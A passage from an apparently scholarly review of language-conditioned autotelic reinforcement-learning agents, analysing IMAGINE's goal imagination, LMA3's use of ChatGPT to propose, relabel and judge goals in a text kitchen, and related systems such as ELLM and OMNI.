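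A bigger complication is that, in these experiments, an achievable goal is one that the designers had already included in their grammar. The last row of the table contains sentences such as "go top center", which a person would take to mean the middle of the top edge. Nothing in Playground prevents the agent from going there, but the goal counts as unachievable because it is not one of the nine zones the designers named. "Go right top" is also in that row, though it is just "go top right" with its words reversed. If these 12 sentences counted as achievable, exactly half of the 136 would be.

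People can understand most of the new sentences, so the rule does well on the first of the three demands. Colas and colleagues note that a goal like "grow any lamp" is meaningful to humans even though it is impossible, and only the 12 contradictory sentences are nonsense.

### What imagination added

In scenes they had not seen before, agents achieved the goals that the partner had described in 95% of attempts. On the held-out goals, agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not. These rates are averages over ten training runs for each kind of agent, with 30 attempts at each goal. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.00005$). Imagination helped whether it began early in training, after 6,000 episodes, or about halfway through, after 48,000.

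Agents with a flat policy gained nothing from imagination. They scored 0.15 with it and 0.17 without it, even though they used the better, object-by-object reward function. Imagination helped only when the policy could transfer what it learned about one object to another.

The improvement from 0.51 to 0.76 is also narrower than it looks, because most of the held-out goals are about growing plants. Without imagination, the agents were already very good at new combinations such as grasping a fly or a blue door, and they failed on flowers. On growing plants they could expect to succeed about half the time, because they did not know which supply a plant needs. Suppose that an agent always succeeds at the 12 easy combinations, succeeds half the time at the 44 growing goals, and never succeeds at the eight flower goals. Its average is then

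$$\frac{12 + 22 + 0}{64} \approx 0.53$$

which is close to the 0.51 that the agents scored. There was little room to improve on the easy combinations, and the agents could not practise the flower goals because they never imagined them. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the growing goals, which means that it came largely from learning one fact about plants.

### Learning that plants need water

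The agents learned from the partner's descriptions to grow animals by bringing them food or water. Nobody told them that plants could grow. Colas and colleagues tested the agents on growing plants before they had begun to imagine goals, and the agents brought food or water with equal probability. This was a sensible guess from what they knew about animals, but food doesn't make plants grow.

Once an agent can imagine "grow any plant", it starts to practise it. Bringing food to a cactus doesn't make it grow, so the reward function returns 0, while bringing water does, so the function returns 1. Over many episodes, the policy shifts towards water. The designers call this behavioural adaptation. Colas and colleagues conclude from it that the world does not have to be as regular as language, because the agent can correct for the exceptions.

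This is the study's most impressive result, because the agent corrected its own mistake on a goal nobody had given it. Its policy had wrongly carried a habit over from animals to plants, but its reward function had correctly extended the meaning of "grow".

The result is less general than it might seem, for two reasons. First, the partner provides water whenever the goal is to grow a plant, whereas food is present only if the one remaining random object happens to be food. This help may have made the lesson easier, and no experiment removes only this help. Second, Playground is an easy setting for the reward function. An agent that takes "grow" to mean "get bigger" will never go wrong there, because nothing in Playground gets bigger without growing, as the household lamp with its telescopic neck can.

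The reward function's F1 score on held-out goals averaged 0.64. In a further test, it did well on four of the five kinds of held-out goal and poorly on the flower goals, so it probably scored above that average on plants. The average score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

### Supplies for the furniture

The process that taught the agents to water plants also led them to bring food and water to furniture. The word-swapping rule turned "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp" just as it turned "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". The policy had learned to grow things by bringing them supplies, so it did the same with furniture. The project page by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) includes a video of this, with a caption that describes such goals as "crazy".

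The lamp never grew, so the agent got no reward. But the agent draws its goals at random rather than by learning progress, so "grow red lamp" was as likely to come up after a hundred failures as before the first. Colas and colleagues recommend using learning progress to choose goals in future versions.

Colas and colleagues compare the behaviour to a child feeding a doll in pretend play. The comparison seems wrong in one respect, because a child who feeds a doll usually knows that it isn't eating, whereas the agent isn't pretending. They describe the behaviour better elsewhere, when they observe that growing a door is a meaningful goal for an agent that does not yet know doors cannot grow. On that reading, the agent is testing a reasonable guess, though oddly it never drops the guess.

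The experimenters counted this behaviour in the agent's favour. They measured exploration by counting "interesting interactions", which are anything the agent does that a person watching could take for purposeful behaviour, whether or not the agent was aiming for it. Bringing water to a plant or to a lamp both count. Agents that imagined goals had more interactions of both kinds than agents that did not, and the two groups had about the same number of the interactions that the partner describes.

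This is a sensible way to measure curiosity. In terms of the three demands, however, it rewards goals that people can understand, whether or not anybody wants them. This hardly matters in Playground, where water doesn't damage sofas and nobody owns them.

### Better and worse ways of imagining

To find out which properties of imagined goals mattered, Colas and colleagues replaced the word-swapping rule with other methods. One, an oracle, imagined exactly the 64 held-out goals. Another discarded half of the sentences that the rule produced. A third kept the rule's achievable goals and added a random string of known words for each of its useless sentences. The last used only random strings. They report the coverage and precision of each method.

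| Method | Coverage | Precision | Success on held-out goals, against no imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swapping rule | 0.87 | 0.45 | Better |
| Oracle | 1 | 1 | Better, and level with the rule |
| Half of the rule's sentences | 0.44 | 0.45 | Better |
| Rule plus random strings | 0.87 | 0.30 | No significant difference |
| Random strings only | about 0 | about 0 | No significant difference |

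Surprisingly, the oracle did no better than the rule, even though more than half of the rule's sentences were impossible or meaningless. The oracle's extra flower goals probably made little difference because the agent's reward function could not evaluate them. The rule's useless sentences apparently did the agent very little harm, at least for this purpose.

Discarding half of the sentences did not hurt much either. Among the goals about growing plants, agents did no better on those they had imagined than on similar ones they had not, and they beat agents without imagination on both. This would be expected if they mainly learned that plants need water, since an agent that learns this by practising on a red rose does not need to learn it again for a blue cactus.

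Adding random strings was more harmful. With the same coverage and a precision of 0.30, the agents no longer did significantly better than agents without imagination, though ten runs are too few to prove that the benefit had disappeared. The drop may have occurred because agents that spent time on meaningless strings had less time for everything else. They had fewer of the interactions that the partner describes than agents that imagined nothing. This suggests that an agent with a richer vocabulary, and so more ways to produce nonsense, would need a way to filter out meaningless goals.

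In *Language-Goal Imagination to Foster Creative Exploration in Deep RL*, a workshop version of the study, Karch, Lair and colleagues (2020) also found that agents with half of the rule's sentences explored the held-out interactions more than agents with all of them. They suspect that an agent with fewer imagined goals practises each one more and so masters it better, and they take this as another argument for choosing goals by learning progress.

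Colas and colleagues describe goals made by swapping words as a sweet spot between familiar sentences, which are boring, and random ones, which are overwhelming. The comparison supports the claim about random sentences, since random strings did not improve success on held-out goals. It gives less support to the idea that impossible goals are useful in themselves, because agents did just as well with the oracle, whose goals were all possible. The one clear effect of the impossible goals was that agents brought more supplies to furniture.

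### A partner who is seldom there

In the main experiments, the partner is always present, always accurate, and never leaves out a true description. No real parent or user is like this, so Colas and colleagues relaxed two of these conditions. They ran each version five times and compared every result with that of agents that had a perfect partner but did not imagine goals.

When the partner was present in a random tenth of episodes, agents that imagined goals did about as well as this baseline. When the partner was present only for the first tenth of training, they did significantly better. The designers compare this schedule to the way children need less attention as they grow up. Early presence probably helps because an agent that learns a good reward function early can use it to teach itself for the rest of training. The agents also matched the baseline when the partner gave only one true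 and one false description per episode, whether in every episode or in half of them.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that imagination can make up for a good deal of missing feedback. The amount of feedback is still large by human standards, since a tenth of the roughly 100,000 episodes in a run is about 10,000, each with a full list of accurate descriptions. Colas and colleagues present the tests as a step towards using descriptions from people, which they had not tried.

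They kept the assumption that the partner is accurate, although a reviewer asked why, and left unreliable feedback to future work. Unreliable feedback could matter more than the partner's absence. If someone watched the household robot pull up the lamp's neck and joked that it had grown the lamp, the robot would store this as an example of success. Its reward function would then learn a slightly different meaning of "grow", which the robot would apply to every goal it invented with the word.

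### Staying inside the grammar

The agent can't invent words. Flowers appear in Playground like any other plant, and the agent can pick them up, but the partner never names them, so Karch and colleagues explain that the agent can never imagine a goal about flowers. When given the goal "grasp red flower" in a test, the agents could in principle have picked out the one red thing whose name they did not know, as children sometimes do to work out new words. They failed to do this, and the unfamiliar word seems to have disturbed their behaviour even though they knew what "red" meant.

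The rule also cannot make a sentence longer or give it a new structure, because it only replaces words in an old sentence. An agent that has heard only about grasping and growing single objects cannot generate the goal of putting one object next to another unless someone first describes such an arrangement to it. Colas and colleagues suggest adding relations between objects to the language, and mention a preliminary experiment.

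The agent did go beyond what it had heard, but every new goal it could achieve was one that the designers had written into their grammar and told the partner not to mention. These goals were new only to the agent and its partner. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected to the term "out-of-distribution goal" for a related reason. Whether a goal is outside the distribution depends on how one models past experience, and a good model of the sentences the agent had heard might well predict new combinations of the same words. That is a fair criticism of the term, though it doesn't change what the agent did.

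The only goals that took the agent beyond its designers' list were the contradictions, the attempts to grow furniture and supplies, and the unnamed places. The designers counted all of these as failures of precision, including the places the agent could have gone to. Their measure therefore could not have shown whether the agent had found something worthwhile that they had not thought of.

The reviewers mostly liked the study but worried about its size. The meta-review of the paper by Colas and colleagues calls the environment "quite simplistic" and asks for a richer grammar. One reviewer doubted that the architecture could extend to other settings. The designers answer that similar word-swapping methods had already helped with more complex language tasks. Their rule needs no grammar in advance, only pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so it could run on ordinary speech. It is much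 less clear that it would work well there, because people seldom produce such pairs, and with a larger vocabulary, two words will more often be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another.

Colas and colleagues also thought it would be interesting to see how pre-trained language models interact with goal imagination. Their group, the Flowers team at the French research institute Inria, later moved in that direction with LMA3, an agent that relies on a language model, and *LittleZoo*, a text version of Playground that language models can act in.

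## What changes when a language model takes the place of the human speaker?

IMAGINE's partner could describe only what its designers had written into a small grammar. Three years later, *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) gave the partner's job to a language model. Its agent, LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), starts without any goals. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) supplies every goal and judges whether the agent has reached it. That model is far weaker than current ones, so its error rates may not apply to them.

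Colas and colleagues used a language model because learning algorithms need far more practice than a person could watch. A run of LMA3 lasts 10,000 episodes, and a person spending a minute describing each one would need about 167 hours. The language model serves as a cultural model, a stand-in for human interests, common sense and customs, though they call it a "crude" one. An earlier system, ELLM, also took goal suggestions from a language model, but it could reward only behaviour that a separate captioning program could describe.

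### One episode in the kitchen

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks a command, such as opening the fridge or slicing a potato. The game has 143 commands, of which 30 to 50 are available at any moment, because some depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent has to take the knife before it can cut anything. An episode lasts 25 commands.

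At the start of an episode, the language model generates a goal for the agent. It receives a transcript of the previous episode, a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has reached before, and instructions to combine two, three or four of these goals into a "new, interesting, or creative goal". In one case, it proposed serving a meal of "a roasted sliced yellow potato and a fried diced green apple". It split this into three subgoals, which were to dice and fry the apple, slice the potato, and cook the potato in the oven.

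For each subgoal, the agent then looks up a list of commands that achieved it in the past, and it runs the lists one after another. One time in five, it cuts the last list short at a random point. It uses any remaining commands for random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried. Suppose it fries the apple, roasts the potato, and then happens to put the apple in the dishwasher.

Next, the language model acts as relabeller. It receives the transcript of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. Its instructions are to choose the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" goals. The relabeller can ignore the goal the agent was pursuing, so the list could include "put an apple in the dishwasher". In this way, the agent gains goals that neither it nor the goal generator had planned.

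Finally, the language model acts as the reward function. It rereads the transcript and judges whether the agent achieved the main goal, each subgoal, and each of the relabeller's descriptions. Colas and colleagues included the descriptions as a double check, since a language model can describe things that did not happen. The main goal can be hard to judge. In the potato example, none of the three subgoals involves serving anything, so the model has to judge whether cooking the food counts as serving a meal.

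The same language model serves as the goal generator, relabeller and reward function, with a different prompt for each. Colas and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0.9 for the first two and 0 for the reward function. Each prompt contains two worked examples. Those for the reward function include the meaningless goal "achieved goal: do xx" and a request for an omelette in a game that has none, and the right answer to both is no. The reward function can therefore reject nonsensical goals, whereas IMAGINE could do so only after failing at them repeatedly.

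### A memory in place of a learned policy

The goal generator combines goals the agent has already mastered, but a new agent has none. LMA3 therefore takes random actions in its first episode, and the relabeller names its first goals. For the next 4,000 episodes, the agent picks uniformly at random from the goals that the relabeller has named and the reward function has confirmed, which lets it concentrate on simple goals before the goal generator starts.

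LMA3 learns skills in a very simple way. For each goal, the agent stores the commands it used from the start of the episode until it succeeded. If it later achieves the same goal with fewer commands, it keeps the shorter list. Over time, this removes many of the irrelevant actions from the first version.

This works only because the kitchen is deterministic. Every episode begins with each object in the same place, and a command always has the same effect in the same situation, so a list that worked once will work again. If the knife started somewhere else, every stored list that involved fetching it could fail. Colas and colleagues accepted this limitation to limit calls to the language model, and because they wanted to study how an agent gets its goals. Unlike IMAGINE's policy, LMA3's memory can't apply what worked on one object to another, so a list for slicing the red apple doesn't help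 with the yellow one.

The preference for short lists also has a drawback that Colas and colleagues do not discuss. If the language model credits the agent a step too early, the incomplete list will replace the correct one because it is shorter. One of the worked examples in the relabeller's prompt makes this mistake. It marks "cut a yellow potato" as achieved at step 84, when the player has picked up the potato but does not slice it until step 85. The worked example for the reward function gives step 85, so the double check may catch some of these errors.

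### Counting nine thousand goals

Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Colas and colleagues ran each version of the agent five times and report averages. For comparison, they trained a more conventional agent on a fixed set of 69 hand-written goals, using a program that recognised each one perfectly.

The figure of 9,000 counts wordings, so "pick up the yellow apple" and "take the yellow apple" are two entries for one action. In one plan for a goal that mentioned only the kitchen cupboard, the goal generator put a potato in the "kitchen cabinet" and an apple in the "cupboard". Combined goals raise the count further, since an agent that can do 69 simple things could in principle describe 2,346 pairs of them (69 × 68 ÷ 2) without learning anything new.

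Most of the 9,000 goals are the relabeller's descriptions of things that had usually already happened, so they are also not imagined goals in the sense used for IMAGINE. Only the goal generator proposes goals that the agent has not yet achieved.

To get a better measure of variety, Colas and colleagues borrowed one from ecology. An ecologist who wants to know how diverse a forest is counts species as well as individual trees. Here the species is the stem of a goal's first word, so "cutting the apple" and "cutting the parsley" are two individuals of the species "cut". Hill's numbers then measure the diversity:

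$$D^q = \left(\sum_{s} p_s^{\,q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of goals with stem $s$, and $q$ sets how much weight common stems get. With $q = 0$, the formula counts the stems. As $q$ approaches 1, it approaches the exponential of Shannon's entropy, which can be read as the number of equally common stems that would be just as hard to predict. Suppose an agent has eight goals, four that begin with "cut", two with "open" and two with "cook". Then $D^0$ is 3 and $D^1$ is about 2.8. If it had six "cut" goals and one of each of the others, $D^0$ would still be 3, but $D^1$ would fall to about 2.1. A third measure adapts the h-index, which scientists use to rate publication records. An agent's score is the largest $h$ for which $h$ different stems each have at least $h$ goals.

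These measures stop an agent from scoring well just by cutting everything in the kitchen, but synonyms still distort them. Colas and colleagues point out that "grab" and "pick up" have different stems but describe much the same behaviour. Some first words do not describe an action. They quote the goal "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish" and another that starts with "choose to place", which would add "aim" and "choose" to the species list.

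They also counted the goals found in only one run across all versions, and measured how far each was from its nearest neighbour in a numerical code for sentence meaning. Synonyms should matter less for this distance, because sentences that mean the same thing should have similar codes. The full LMA3 found more of these unique goals than its reduced versions did, and its unique goals were further from other goals on average.

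### What a few examples in the prompt changed

Colas and colleagues tested how much a little human advice could change what the agent describes. The relabeller's prompt normally contained 11 simple examples, such as "roast a white onion". For the full LMA3, they wrote more abstract ones, such as "use the oven for the second time", "open three containers" and "leave and come back to the kitchen". They report 11 of these too, but the prompt in their appendix contains ten.

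The new examples produced a lasting rise in the diversity of goals. A significantly larger share of goals combined several actions or repetitions, which Colas and colleagues detected by searching for words such as "and", "two" and "several times". The share that named a category, such as "ingredient" or "container", also rose significantly, but not by much.

A sentence or two of human writing thus shaped thousands of goals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, however, because Colas and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning that comes with them. The new reasoning includes advice, for instance that mentioning consecutive steps is an interesting way to describe goals. It is also unclear how much the agent's behaviour changed, because a relabeller that tends to name combinations will label more goals in the same transcript, although the agent may later pursue those goals.

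Colas and colleagues built further reduced versions of the agent to see what each part contributed. The last column of the table gives success on the 69 hand-written goals at the end of training.

| Version | Diversity of goals | Success on 69 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | Highest | 0.98 |
| Without abstract examples | Lower | 0.99 |
| Without abstract examples or goal generator | Slightly lower again | 0.98 |
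| Without abstract examples or step-by-step reasoning | Much lower | 0.96 |
| Agent trained on the 69 goals | Restricted to the 69 | 1.00 |

The goal generator made only a small difference to diversity, even though it is the part that proposes new goals. Asking the language model to reason before answering made a much larger difference. So LMA3's diversity came mainly from how well the model described what the agent had done.

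### A score of 0.98

The scores on the 69 goals need careful interpretation, although they look like the clearest result. The goals cover picking up, cutting, cooking and eating food, opening containers, and one recipe from a cookbook in the kitchen. The LMA3 agents had no access to this list, but most versions learned to reach a large fraction of the goals during training.

The figure of 0.98 comes from an extra step at the end. Colas and colleagues gave the trained agent its competitor's perfect relabelling program, which searched the agent's memory for any stored list of commands that achieved one of the 69 goals. If the agent had diced the red potato while doing something else, and its own relabeller had recorded only the other task, the program would find the dicing and store it under the right name. The agent took no further actions in the kitchen.

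The score therefore means that the agents had done nearly everything on the list at some point and had kept a record that included it. Colas and colleagues conclude that the agents reached the goals but sometimes failed to label them. The recipe is the most impressive case because the agent had to fetch cilantro and parsley from the fridge, find the knife in a cupboard, slice the parsley, and prepare and eat the meal. Two of the five full LMA3 agents had done this, as had three of the five agents without the abstract examples.

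The score does not show that the agent could do these things when asked. For that, somebody had to go through its memory with a program that had the meaning of each goal built in, and such a program would be hard to write for "tidy the kitchen". The score is also not good evidence that the language model's goals led the agent to these skills. The version without the goal generator scored the same. No version acted at random throughout, so the results don't show how much an agent would discover by chance. Chance could account for a good deal, because a run includes 250,000 commands in a kitchen that never changes, and the agent favors commands it has rarely used.

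### How often the model misjudges

Colas and colleagues checked the reward function against human judgement on 100 transcripts. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 56 of them and failed in 44. The language model rejected 9% of the true successes (about five transcripts) and accepted 9% of the true failures (about four).

This is quite good for a 2023 model judging free-form goals in ordinary English, though the sample is small. Four errors in 44 are compatible with a true error rate between about 4% and 21%. A false rejection makes the agent miss a skill that it may well discover again, but a false acceptance stores a failed attempt in memory as a skill. For a goal that the agent rarely achieves, false successes could outnumber real ones.

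LMA3's other results also depend on this judge. Colas and colleagues tested whether the agents had mastered the goals they discovered by sampling sets of 200 goals and asking the agents to carry them out, and the same language model decided whether they had succeeded. A consistent error in the model's judgments would lead it to wrongly accept a skill in both training and the test.

The relabeller's double check has the same weakness, because one model checks its own descriptions. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels failed attempts by language-model agents, adds a second model from a different developer. The first model writes a new request that the failed attempt would have fulfilled. The second is told to give an independent opinion and to accept the request only if the record clearly supports every part of it. Two models may still share blind spots, but they are less likely to make the same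 mistake than one model asked twice.

### Wasting food and cooking recipes

Many of the goals sound like things people say about kitchens. Besides simple goals such as "open the fridge", the agents collected "cook two red ingredients", "refrigerate the yellow apple" and "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher". IMAGINE could not have produced these from its own sentences, because they use words that its partner would have had to say first. Several of the words are not in CookingWorld's vocabulary.

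Colas and colleagues quote "waste food" as an example of an abstractly worded goal, next to "wield the knife", but do not comment on it further or describe what the agent had done to be given that label. Any English speaker knows that the phrase is a criticism, but LMA3 treats it like any other goal. The relabeller supplied the words, the agent stored a list of commands under them, and during the first 4,000 episodes it would have been as likely to practise wasting food as opening the fridge. The household robot's "break the mug" had the same problem, but there the criticism was in the speaker's tone. In "waste food", it is part of the meaning of "waste", and the agent still does not use it.

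Colas and colleagues report that the goal generator's high-level goals varied little. They quote one about rearranging an apple and a potato in a cupboard, but describe the rest as recipes that differed only in their ingredients or in some property, such as being vegetarian or colourful. They attribute the lack of variety to the environment, a kitchen with ingredients and appliances that offers little to do besides cook.

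That is surely part of the explanation. But the relabeller worked in the same kitchen and came up with wasting food and packing apples in the dishwasher, so other ideas were possible there. The prompt may have contributed, since it requires instructions that all serve one main goal, and its two worked examples are the household jobs "do the dishes" and "prepare a fire in the chimney". The language model may also default to what people most often write about in such a setting.

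A later experiment supports this last explanation. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, choose its own tasks in a computer's file system. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to recognise square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues observe that these tasks are common in the text such models train on. The agent kept to familiar exercises even though a file system is much less confining than a kitchen with seven ingredients. It also repeated tasks when it had not recorded doing them.

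### Why Colas and colleagues consider IMAGINE weaker

According to Colas and colleagues, IMAGINE needed a simulated person to supply its first goals and could then imagine only slight variations on them. They attribute this to its simple word-swapping rule, its lack of grounding, and a reward function that did not generalise far. They did not run IMAGINE in CookingWorld, but reasoned about what it would do there. The simulated person would describe the 69 hand-written goals, and IMAGINE would swap words between them. The results would either make no sense, like "open the parsley", or already be on the list. IMAGINE would then have no more goals than the agent trained on the 69, and would have to learn a reward function that the other agent is given.

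The argument is sound for those 69 goals, but it depends on the simulated person having already described every sensible combination. In Playground, the partner didn't mention growing plants, so IMAGINE could discover that for itself. The two systems also address different questions, since IMAGINE learned its language from scratch and LMA3 did not. LMA3 is better at producing many goals, but it was not built to learn skills that carry over to new objects, and the evidence for that ability is still stronger for IMAGINE.

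### What was lost

Neither agent had a human speaker. IMAGINE's scripted partner never gave a false description. LMA3's language model partner could give false ones, but it could also describe anything expressible in English and judge goals that take many steps, such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

A person would also have adapted to the agent. Once a child has mastered a skill, a parent stops remarking on it and starts to notice harder ones. LMA3's relabeller sees only the latest episode, so it might be just as likely to mention an open fridge in the last episode as in the first. Colas and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the agent track its own success rate or learning progress so that the descriptions can become more demanding, though even then LMA3 could not ask anyone a question.

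A person also knows what matters to them. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science, to examine how selective a partner should be. An agent explored how to freeze and boil water in a kitchen, and a scripted partner named goals that the agent had achieved. Feedback worked better when the partner named only goals relevant to freezing and boiling. When the partner named everything, the agent's memory filled up with detailed, trivial goals, and the agent failed to make the harder discoveries.

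This casts some doubt on 9,000 goals as a sign of success. LMA3's relabeller names at most ten goals and looks for interesting ones, but it has to judge what is interesting without knowing what anyone wants from the agent. In the ScienceWorld study, by contrast, the experimenters decided in advance which goals were relevant. A language model could also select relevant goals if somebody told it what to look for, and the effect of the abstract examples suggests that it would respond to such guidance.

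The language model was cheaper than a person, but the experiments still took 550,000 calls and cost about 4,400 dollars at the prices of the time, or about 240 dollars per run. Colas and colleagues estimated that training a large neural network to carry out the goals would take about a hundred times as many episodes, raising the cost of a single run to about 22,400 dollars. They suggested training smaller models to take over the relabelling and judging.

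A company can also withdraw a model that an experiment depends on. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on 13 September 2024, so nobody can now rerun the experiment exactly through OpenAI's service. OpenAI plans to shut down the last of the gpt-3.5-turbo models on 23 October 2026. Colas and colleagues promised to release their code, but it does not seem to be publicly available, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

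### What came after

Later systems have replaced LMA3's weaker parts one at a time. Much of this work comes from the Flowers team at Inria and began with the skill memory. *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) adapted relabelling to agents in which the language model itself chooses the actions and learns from the results. *MAGELLAN* (2025) built on this with an agent that predicts its own learning progress and uses the predictions to choose among many goals expressed in words, much as Colas and colleagues had proposed. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model selects skills and a lower-level policy learns to carry them out. Both continue to train as the goals get harder.

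Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept LMA3's relabeller and trained a neural network on its output in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*. Their agent plays Craftax, a survival game. After an attempt, a language model reads the transcript and proposes instructions the agent might have been following. Zhang and colleagues convert each instruction and each moment of play into a list of numbers, and count the instruction as fulfilled when the two lists are similar enough, rather than asking the language model to judge. Averaged over three runs, their agent learned faster and completed more kinds of instruction than the alternatives they tried. They found that language models sometimes give misleading descriptions, especially of long transcripts, so they added instructions generated by simple rules.

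In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025), one language-model agent explores, writes instructions that describe what it did, and trains a second agent on the pairs of instructions and actions. It then gathers more examples of what the second agent struggles with. This teacher is still a program, but it gives the learner some of the attention that LMA3's relabeller did not. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling to robot policies that act on camera images and instructions. A person chooses a task that the robot can't yet do, and the robot trains on what its failed attempts did accomplish to get better at the original task. The robot learns from failure as LMA3's agent does, but it does not set its own goals.

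The closest successor in spirit is probably *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026), which put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island with some cubes, a rock and a ring. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, controlled each copy for 30 hours. It received no task, only a description of its character as curious and easily bored. The agents stacked towers, bowled the rock at cubes, laid out constellations, and in one case built a heart in memory of a ring that had fallen into the sea. These activities are much more varied than recipes, though the agent that built the heart spent the second half of its run laying out one ground pattern after another.

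Eko, like LMA3, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps its skills in a memory outside it, as notes in English that the agent writes for itself. These notes survive when the island and the model's working context reset every hour. Cloos and colleagues tested the agents afterwards on four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and the agents generally did better than those without the experience. Deleting the notes on a technique made the agents worse at the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief improved their performance.

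These notes can contain mistakes, as LMA3's stored lists can, but an agent that reads its notes can also doubt them. LMA3 can revise an entry only by finding a shorter one. One Eko had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed on anything. Some hours in, it tried again from a higher position, succeeded, and went on to use the rock in its attempts to reach the island's highest point. The Eko agents rarely deleted anything they had written, though.

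## What other ways are there to give agents their goals in language?

LMA3 uses one language model to propose goals, describe results and judge success. Other systems give a language model a smaller role. It may suggest goals while a separate program checks them, sort a list of goals that a person wrote, or predict which goals on the list the agent is about to learn. The other parts of these systems, such as a captioning program, a fixed list of goals or a game's programming interface, also limit what the agent can pursue.

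### Suggestions from a description of the scene

An agent that seeks novelty can spend all its training rearranging furniture, since every arrangement is new. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM to steer exploration towards things people might plausibly do.

At each step, a captioning program describes what the agent can see. A language model reads this caption along with a list of verbs and answers the question "What do you do?" In the household robot's kitchen, a caption that mentions a fern and a full watering can might prompt the suggestion "water the fern". ELLM discards suggestions that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. Then a second captioner describes what the agent's latest action did. Another model converts this new caption $c$ and each suggestion $g_i$ into lists of numbers,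 $E(c)$ and $E(g_i)$, and the reward depends on how similar they are:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot can therefore earn a reward when the caption reads "you watered the plant", although the suggestion used a different noun.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They added senseless actions, such as eating a zombie, so that common sense would help. With no reward from the game, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three, while an agent with exact, hand-written rewards for sensible goals unlocked about nine.

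Of the language model's suggestions, 64.9% were sensible, suited to the scene and possible. Another 16.4% lacked common sense, 13.6% did not fit the scene, and 5.0% were impossible in Crafter, such as building a house. Among the goals that earned a reward, none were impossible, but the share that lacked common sense rose to 32.4%. The agent could not achieve impossible goals in the game, but ELLM relied on the language model alone to avoid goals that lacked common sense.

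Surprisingly, agents that could not see the suggested goals explored about as well as agents that could. Du and colleagues think these agents may have inferred the goals from the scene. Seeing the goals did help later, when the agents had to learn specific tasks. The agents that could not see the goals do not meet the definition of an autotelic agent, because language shapes their rewards without giving them a goal to represent.

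The captioner limits ELLM's goals because the agent gets no reward for a suggested goal unless some caption resembles it. In most of the experiments, the captions came from the game's internal state, which a real kitchen doesn't provide. Du and colleagues also tried a captioner trained on 1,747 human and synthetic labels. It rarely missed a real achievement but often credited the agent with things it had not done. ELLM performed worse with this captioner, but still fairly well.

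The language model also limits the agent by omitting useful goals. Its suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent in Crafter needs before it can mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

They also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot has to put misplaced objects where people think they belong. Here the model answered yes or no for each pairing of an object with a place. It correctly rejected at least 87% of the wrong places in every room, but accepted only 50% to 87.5% of the right ones. Some answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, so the reference answers may reflect one set of preferences among several. ELLM did better than its competitors in three of the four rooms.

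### Sorting tasks by interest

An omission is less of a problem if a person writes the list of goals and a language model only sorts it. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a model this way in *OMNI* because they thought learning progress alone was not enough to identify goals worth practising. A robot could keep getting better at arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns and never move on to anything else.

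OMNI tests the agent on its tasks at regular intervals and keeps two running averages of its success on each, one of which lags behind the other. The agent practises a task more often when the gap between the task's two averages is larger. OMNI then gives a language model a description of the game, some examples of interesting choices, and the tasks that the agent already does well, and the model labels other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of a boring task by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practises it.

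Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter with 15 tasks from the original game, 90 boring tasks that repeated them in larger numbers (such as "collect 5 wood"), and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over ten runs.

| How the agent picked tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Success on interesting tasks |
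|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

Agents that ignored boring tasks learned more of those tasks, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can often collect several pieces. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks in simple English, the agents learned eight tasks with OMNI, four with learning progress alone and one with random choice.

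The language model did nearly as well as an oracle that knew the right labels. But the labels were easy to guess, because the model only had to notice that one task repeated another. Zhang and colleagues' two other tests, in which the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms of interesting ones, required much the same ability. None of the tests asked the model to choose between two quite different tasks that a person might find more or less worthwhile. OMNI assumes that a model trained on human writing shares human interests, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* gives reason to doubt this.

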